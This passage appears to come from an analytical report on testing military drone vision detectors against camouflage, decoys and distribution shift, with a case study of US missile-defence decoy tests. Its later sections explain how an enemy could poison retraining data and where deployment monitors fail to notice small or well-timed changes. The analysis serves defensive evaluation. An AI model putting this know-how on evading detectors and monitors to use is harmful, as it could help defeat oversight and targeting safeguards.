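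Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny everyday photographs. They applied it to shifts in colour, hue, brightness and saturation, and calculating a guarantee took about 25 seconds at 99.9% confidence. One version guaranteed 87.1% accuracy for colour shifts of any size. That guarantee does not cover a crew repainting a truck, because these shifts change the balance of red, green and blue across the whole picture, while paint changes only the truck.

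Under their definition, the distance between two pictures is infinite if no permitted transformation turns one into the other. No shift in colour balance can hide a howitzer's barrel under a net. Because the Wasserstein distance is an average, a single netted truck in a thousand makes it infinite, and the guarantee no longer applies. Testers could set the netted trucks aside and assume that the detector misses them all, but they would need to know how many there are.

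Decoys cause the same problem for a different reason. The guarantee covers only changes in how things look, so the distance is also infinite if the share of pictures with each correct label changes. When an enemy puts out more dummies, the share of pictures whose correct label is "not a vehicle" rises.

Measuring distance pixel by pixel avoids the infinities, because some amount of editing turns any picture into any other. But by this measure, a picture of a repainted vehicle is very far from the original. Suppose a truck fills a square of 10 by 10 pixels, and new paint changes the brightness of each colour in each pixel by half its full range. The distance is about 8.7 units. Even with σ at one unit, which would make a picture very grainy, no guarantee remains at that distance.

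If only one truck in ten has the new paint, the average distance falls to about 0.87, and the theorem guarantees only that accuracy will drop by no more than 33 points. Counting the painted trucks would give a better guarantee, because changing a tenth of the pictures can't lower accuracy by more than 10 points, even if the model gets every painted truck wrong.

By these measures, a change of light at dusk might lie within a useful distance of the test images, but nets, decoys and fresh paint do not. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may not suit more sophisticated changes, and leave weather to future work. A better measure would treat images of the same truck with and without a net as close, but no published guarantee seems to use such a measure for military vehicles.

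### Sorting conditions by the enemy's response

The remaining option is to divide the conditions between the two existing claims. A condition belongs in the adversarial claim if the enemy can make it more frequent in response to the weapon, and in the statistical claim otherwise. No military or standards body seems to have adopted this rule. It follows from the dependence criterion, except that testers have to ask what the enemy could do rather than what it has done, because they usually work before the enemy has seen the weapon.

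The rule assumes that a random-sample estimate stays accurate only if the frequencies behind it don't change in response to the weapon, and that someone can tell in advance which ones will. The first premise is fairly secure, but the second is harder to defend, as five cases show.

| Condition | Can the enemy cause more of it? | Claim | What testers would need to ask others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | No, but it can travel more often in snow | Statistical for normal traffic, adversarial for timed journeys | How long can enemy supplies wait? |
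| Netting | Yes, while it has nets | Statistical for the usual nets, adversarial for extra ones | How many nets would crews use anyway? |
| Computed pattern | Yes | Adversarial | Does the enemy have the detector or a good stand-in? |
| Decoys | Yes | Adversarial, with a limit on their number | How many can the enemy build, and how bad is a wasted shot? |
| New factory-built vehicle | Only slowly | Statistical, with an expiry date | What is the enemy building, and why? |

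Snow and netting fall under both claims because the rule sorts frequencies instead of objects. Testers need to estimate how many nets crews would have hung anyway and how many they hung in response to the drones, but they don't need to know which nets are which.

The statistical claim should cover a new truck that the enemy buys because it is cheap to run, but testers can't sample it in advance. The claim can therefore cover only the vehicles now in use, and it should lapse when intelligence officers report a new one. Crews can build a home-made shed over a tank in days, while a new vehicle takes years. If crews began choosing sheds for their effect on detectors, the adversarial claim would cover sheds instead.

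A critic could object that, given enough time, an enemy can make almost any condition more common. It can redesign its trucks, plant trees along its roads or move its supply routes to a foggier valley. Under the rule, the adversarial claim would then cover nearly everything, leaving little to sample.

The best reply is to give the claim a time limit. If a claim is valid for three months and the enemy needs three years to field a new truck, testers can treat the mix of factory-built trucks as fixed, but not their paint, which the enemy can change within those three months. The same condition could then belong in the statistical claim for a short campaign and in the adversarial claim for a long war.

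Testers can combine the two claims in one figure. Let r be the failure rate from random trials, w the worst failure rate that the enemy can cause within the agreed limits, and q the largest share of encounters that it can change within the time limit. The overall failure rate is then at most

(1 − q) × r + q × w

This is the formula for timed snow journeys, with any enemy response in place of snow. If r is 1% and w is 25%, the result is 5.8% when q is 20% and 10.6% when q is 40%.

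This seems the most useful of the four approaches because it uses random samples where they are reliable and worst-case tests where they aren't. It also borrows from the others. w has to come from tests on specific conditions, such as 104 trials with nets, and from limits on what crews can spend. An opposing force could provide a rough estimate of q if it had as much time as the enemy would.

Sorting mistakes have different consequences. If testers put extra netting in the statistical claim, they may approve a detector that stops working once crews respond, whereas if they put ordinary mud in the adversarial claim, they may reject a detector that would have worked well. A force with no other way to stop enemy trucks might reasonably worry more about the second mistake, while one that operates near civilians might worry more about the first. A commander has to decide which mistake matters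 more, because testers have no special knowledge of how much harm a missed truck or a wrong strike would do.

The value of q is also outside the testers' expertise. It depends on how many nets the enemy has, whether it has recovered a drone, and how long its front-line units can go without a delivery. Intelligence officers may know some of this but could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If they put q at 20% and the testers suspect 40%, more trials won't settle the disagreement, because trials can measure r and w but not what the enemy will be able to do next month.

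## What follows when neither claim covers them

Each of the four ways of assigning conditions works only if somebody applies it. If nobody does, camouflage netting can be missing from the evidence for a truck detector even though no one decided to leave it out.

Suppose two teams test the detector. The reliability team leaves out deliberate enemy acts, which it cannot sample, and the security team leaves out ordinary scenery. Both write accurate reports, and a third person uses them to write the assurance argument. Neither report mentions trucks under nets, so nothing prompts that person to ask about them.

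### The unstated premise

Even if a truck detector passes its random trials on representative roads and withstands every attack in the threat model, it doesn't follow that the detector is fit for use. The assurance argument also needs this premise:

*The statistical claim or the adversarial claim covers every condition that the detector will meet in use.*

People probably leave this out because it sounds too obvious to write down. If the reliability team classifies conditions by intent, while the security team looks only for edited signals and computed patterns, a net that a crew hung by hand counts as neither natural nor adversarial. Every condition would be one or the other if "adversarial" simply meant "not natural".

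Once the premise is written down, a reviewer can check it by listing conditions seen at the front and asking which test covers each. The list will be incomplete, but even a short one would probably include nets.

### How much the omission costs

Let u be the share of encounters that neither claim covers, and b the highest failure rate that the tests allow in the rest. Covered encounters add at most (1 − u) × b to the overall failure rate. Nobody has evidence about the others, so a guarantee has to allow for all of them failing:

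failure rate ≤ (1 − u) × b + u

If b is 1% and u is 10%, the bound is 0.9% + 10%, or 10.9%.

| Uncovered share u | Bound if b = 1% | Bound if b = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.99% | 1.10% |
| 5% | 5.95% | 5.10% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 10.09% |
| 25% | 25.75% | 25.08% |

Reducing b from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as many clean trials. If 10% of encounters are uncovered, that reduction improves the guarantee by only 0.8 percentage points, while halving the uncovered share improves it by about five.

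The 10.9% bound is a poor forecast because it counts every netted truck as missed, which nobody expects. The detector in the TNO experiment still recognised many netted vehicles without any training on camouflage. If the developer can show that the detector misses at most 40% of netted trucks, that figure belongs in the argument, which then covers nets. The bound falls to 0.9% + 0.1 × 40%, or 4.9%.

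The bound also depends on u, which is usually a guess. If the enemy can put nets on as many trucks as it likes, u could approach 100%, and the guarantee would be worthless.

### Decoys in US missile-defence tests

The Pentagon has faced a version of this problem for more than 25 years with Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the system meant to protect the United States from long-range missiles. Its interceptors each carry a "kill vehicle" that steers into a warhead in space. Because there is almost no air there, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so an attacker can surround the warhead with balloons as decoys.

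Wright explains in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019) that the kill vehicle sees every object as a point of light until a second or two before impact. It has to pick out the warhead mainly by brightness and flicker, which it compares with stored descriptions of what to expect. In two early flights in 1997 and 1998, a kill vehicle flew past a group of objects without trying to hit any of them. It could not tell some of the decoys from the mock warhead, and later tests left those decoys out.

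| Intercept tests | Decoys | Result for the decoys |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 (three tests) | One 2.2-metre balloon | About six times as bright as the warhead; did not inflate properly in the third test |
| 2001 (two) | One 1.7-metre balloon | Probably over three times as bright |
| March and October 2002 | One large balloon, two small ones | Large one much brighter, small ones much dimmer |
| December 2002, 2004, 2005 | Not reported | Interceptor problems ended the tests early |
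| 2006, 2007 | None | The agency left them out because the flight path was new |
| December 2008 | Balloons | Did not deploy |
| 2010 (two), 2013 | Planned | All three tests failed for other reasons |
| 2014 | Apparently two | The agency rated the task of telling objects apart as near the minimum difficulty |
| 2017 | Apparently one | Much dimmer than the warhead |

The third test shows how much the system relied on advance information. When the decoy balloon failed to inflate properly, the head of the programme said it would not look as expected, which "presents a problem for the system". The change had made an easy decoy potentially difficult. The test failed for another reason, so it did not show whether the kill vehicle would have handled the altered decoy.

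There was a reasonable case for starting with easy decoys. If an interceptor misses, engineers want to know whether it steered badly or chose the wrong object, and that is easier to tell when the choice is easy. The Missile Defense Agency described its approach as "crawl, walk, run" in replies to critics that it gave Congress, reprinted in Satellite Today's *MDA Lists Allegations Against Missile Defense Systems And Gives Response To Criticism* (2008). It said the early tests were meant to prove that one object could hit another in space, and that the next long-range test would include countermeasures. The balloons in the December 2008 test then failed to deploy.

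The agency also disputed that its decoys were too easy. It told Congress that it had designed the early ones to match certain classified characteristics of the warhead, and that the system no longer had advance knowledge of its target. Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat* reports that after the 2017 test, the agency's director called it realistic and confirmed that it had included decoys. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Senior Science Fellow Philip Coyle Quoted in Reuters* (2017), Coyle, a former Pentagon test director, said the decoys looked like "specks of sand" beside a bright warhead. Greaves, speaking for the agency, replied in the same piece that it tests against threats it expects adversaries could use.

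Outsiders can't easily settle this. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), the agency announced in May 2002 that it would classify details of the targets in all future tests. This had a plausible security reason, because an enemy could use those details to design better decoys. But the secrecy also makes it harder to check whether a test left out anything important.

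### Where the dispute stands

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) counts 11 successful intercepts in 20 tests since 1999. It found that no test up to 2021 had included complex countermeasures, and that in every successful one the testers chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. In October 2025, the Missile Defense Agency claimed in an internal memo that its interceptors had shown "a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade". Senator Markey's office quoted the memo from a Bloomberg report in a 2025 letter asking the Pentagon how closely its tests resemble real engagements.

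*A House of Dynamite Gets It Right* (Grego, 2025) points out that there were only three tests in the last decade, none with countermeasures that would challenge the system. By the zero-failure formula, three successes in three independent trials support a success rate of at least 37% at 95% confidence, and only against attacks like the ones in the tests.

These critics are not fully independent. Grego co-wrote the American Physical Society report, which relies on Wright for its account of the decoys, and both she and Wright wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long criticised the programme. But the Pentagon's own test director (DOT&E) makes a similar point in *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter in the office's annual report of March 2026. The chapter credits the system with a demonstrated ability to stop a small number of missiles "employing simple countermeasures".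 It also reports that testing has included a limited variety of realistic countermeasures, and that adversaries develop threats faster than the agency develops targets and models to represent them.

According to DOT&E, the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new capability rather than to be operationally realistic. DOT&E rejected the agency's test plan in December 2024 because there were too few resources for future flights, although new funding for test ships has since resolved one of its main objections. Simulation hasn't filled the gap, since GAO (2024) found that the agency was testing its next interceptor with simulations that don't fully represent how the interceptor will be used.

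The memo and DOT&E could both be right. An interceptor can hit every target in its recent tests even if nobody knows how it would do against a good decoy. DOT&E's wording includes the condition "simple countermeasures", but the sentence quoted from the memo doesn't. An official who read only that sentence would have no reason to think it left anything out.

Firing more interceptors may help less than it seems to, because they can all fail for the same reason. If each had an independent 55% chance of success, four would have a 96% chance of destroying the target. But the American Physical Society notes that extra interceptors don't help when all of them fail to tell the warhead from a decoy. Similarly, four drones with the same detector could all fly past the same netted truck.

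### An exclusion that anyone can read

A 1967 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulation, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13), explicitly exempts licence applicants from having to design nuclear plants to withstand enemy attacks. In *Attacks and destructive acts* (2007), the commission applied the same exclusion to early site permits and standard reactor designs.

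A Miami resident soon challenged the exclusion because he feared that planned reactors nearby could be bombed from Cuba, according to a 1968 court opinion on Justia. The court upheld the commission's position. The resident may have had good reason to worry, but he could at least find out that the government's armed forces, not the plant's designers, were responsible for addressing that danger.

The exclusion covers an enemy "whether a foreign government or other person", but separate rules require plants to guard against sabotage, so somebody still has to judge which attackers fall under which rule. A plant owner who assumed that the army would stop every intruder could recreate the original problem.

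The rule makes sense for a power plant because another organisation defends the country. The armed forces are that organisation, and they bought a drone's detector to find an enemy's trucks. If their threat model excludes what the enemy does to hide those trucks, they can't leave the risk to anyone else.

### What a monitor can tell the force

After a detector enters service, a force can use monitoring software to look for conditions the tests missed. The monitor compares recent inputs with a reference set, such as the test images, and raises an alarm when they differ too much. It may compare the images themselves, the detector's scores, or values from inside the model.

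The more common a change is, the sooner it can be detected from the share of inputs a monitor flags. Suppose a hypothetical monitor flags 80% of trucks in new paint and 5% of trucks in ordinary paint. If one truck in ten has new paint, the share flagged rises from 5% to 12.5%, and after about 76 trucks that rise is three times the usual random fluctuation. If only one in 100 has new paint, the share rises to 5.75%, and it takes about 7,600 trucks for the rise to be three times the usual fluctuation.

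This assumes that the monitor examines the trucks. If it checks only objects the detector has found, it won't check the ones the detector missed. It could check whole images instead, but a truck that fills 10 by 10 pixels takes up only about 0.02% of a 640 by 640 image. New paint on something that small may not change the image's overall statistics enough to raise an alarm.

A monitor can also miss an enemy who times truck journeys for snow, because the reference set already includes snowy images and the weather is no different from usual. More trucks are now on the road when it snows, but a detector that works poorly in snow won't count them correctly.

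Recent experiments give some reason for caution. The weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tested in 2026 failed to isolate fog, even though the researchers had named it in advance. A monitor that tracks only colour and general texture might also miss a switch from random splinter camouflage to the computed Fraunhofer patterns. Neither experiment tested a monitor on a fielded weapon, and there seem to be no published figures for such a monitor.

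Reviewing real engagements can help. DOT&E reports that the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of recent combat was "highly valuable" for improving software and finding features to add to tests. But the office has no access to the US Army's data on how Patriot air-defence systems performed in Ukraine, which limits what its testers can learn from those engagements.

### Who changed the inputs?

An alarm shows that inputs have changed, but the right response depends on the cause.

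| Cause | Sensible first response | What could go wrong if the force only retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Winter arrived | Retrain on snow and repeat the tests | Probably little |
| Crews hung more nets because the drones missed netted trucks | Restrict automatic searches until testers measure the miss rate | Crews could switch to another cover |
| Engineers computed a pattern on a recovered detector | Find out how they got it | They could get the new model the same way and compute another pattern |

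Analysts can look for clues to the cause. Snow falls on civilian vans as well as army trucks, so a change that appears only on military vehicles probably came from the enemy. A change that follows soon after each model update suggests the enemy is responding to the detector. To investigate a leak, analysts could compare the enemy's pattern with random ones in the same colours, as described for splinter camouflage.

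None of these clues is conclusive. For example, an army might repaint its trucks for winter just after a model update. While analysts work out what happened, the force still has to decide whether to keep using the detector, and it faces the same trade-off between missed trucks and wrong strikes as in bad weather.

### Retraining on pictures the enemy controls

Retraining is also risky because the enemy controls what its vehicles look like while the force is collecting images. Suppose the enemy parks 200 striped dummies beside a road and drives 20 striped trucks along it. Analysts label every object correctly, and 91% of the striped objects in the new training set are dummies. A model trained on these images may learn to treat stripes as a sign of a dummy. The enemy can then remove the dummies and paint stripes on the rest of its trucks, which the model may misclassify as dummies.

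Nobody has hacked a file or changed a label in this example, so a digital signature on every image would be valid and a search for tampering would find nothing.

Automatic labelling could corrupt training data even if the enemy didn't plan it. If a force uses its current detector to label new footage, and the detector misses 40% of netted trucks, the missed trucks enter the training set as background. The next model then learns from them to treat netted trucks as background.

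The force can reduce both dangers by having people label a random sample of the footage and by testing each new model on images the enemy did not influence, such as photographs of captured trucks that the force painted itself. It can also keep the old model running and investigate when its output differs from the new model's. The force may not have time for these checks if the enemy changes its camouflage every few weeks. The checks also can't show what the enemy plans to do after the retraining.

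Missile defence faces a similar problem, because the kill vehicle relies on stored descriptions of warheads. An enemy that knows foreign sensors are watching its peacetime launches could choose what to show them and use different decoys in a war.

### What an honest statement would contain

If a force decides to use a detector despite the omission, the assurance argument should state it. For the truck detector, the statement might read as follows:

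- No test covers trucks under nets, or trucks in paint that was absent from the test images.
- Intelligence officers estimate that these make up 10% of encounters this month, and the share could double.
- The tests therefore guarantee a miss rate of at most 10.9%, or 20.8% if the share doubles. The true rate may be much lower.
- Analysts will check a random sample of footage each week, and a named officer can stop automatic searches if they find too many missed trucks.
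- The estimate lapses after one month, or sooner if the enemy changes its camouflage.
- A named official has read this statement and accepts the risk.

A security officer might object that the statement would show the enemy how to hide. That is a good reason to classify it, but the people who approve and use the weapon still need to see it.

Testers can report what they left out, but somebody else has to accept the risk. For US weapons that need senior review, the three officials who approve fielding are the obvious choice. For a drone outside that review, it could be the commander who authorises its use. Neither the officials nor the commander is likely to bear the consequences personally. Those fall on soldiers who depend on the drone to stop enemy supplies, or on civilians if it strikes the wrong target.

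An official who finds 10.9% too high can also narrow the detector's permitted use. If human operators took over the roads with many netted trucks, and only 2% of the detector's remaining encounters fell outside both claims, the bound for automatic searches would fall to 2.98%. The operators would then need their own tests.
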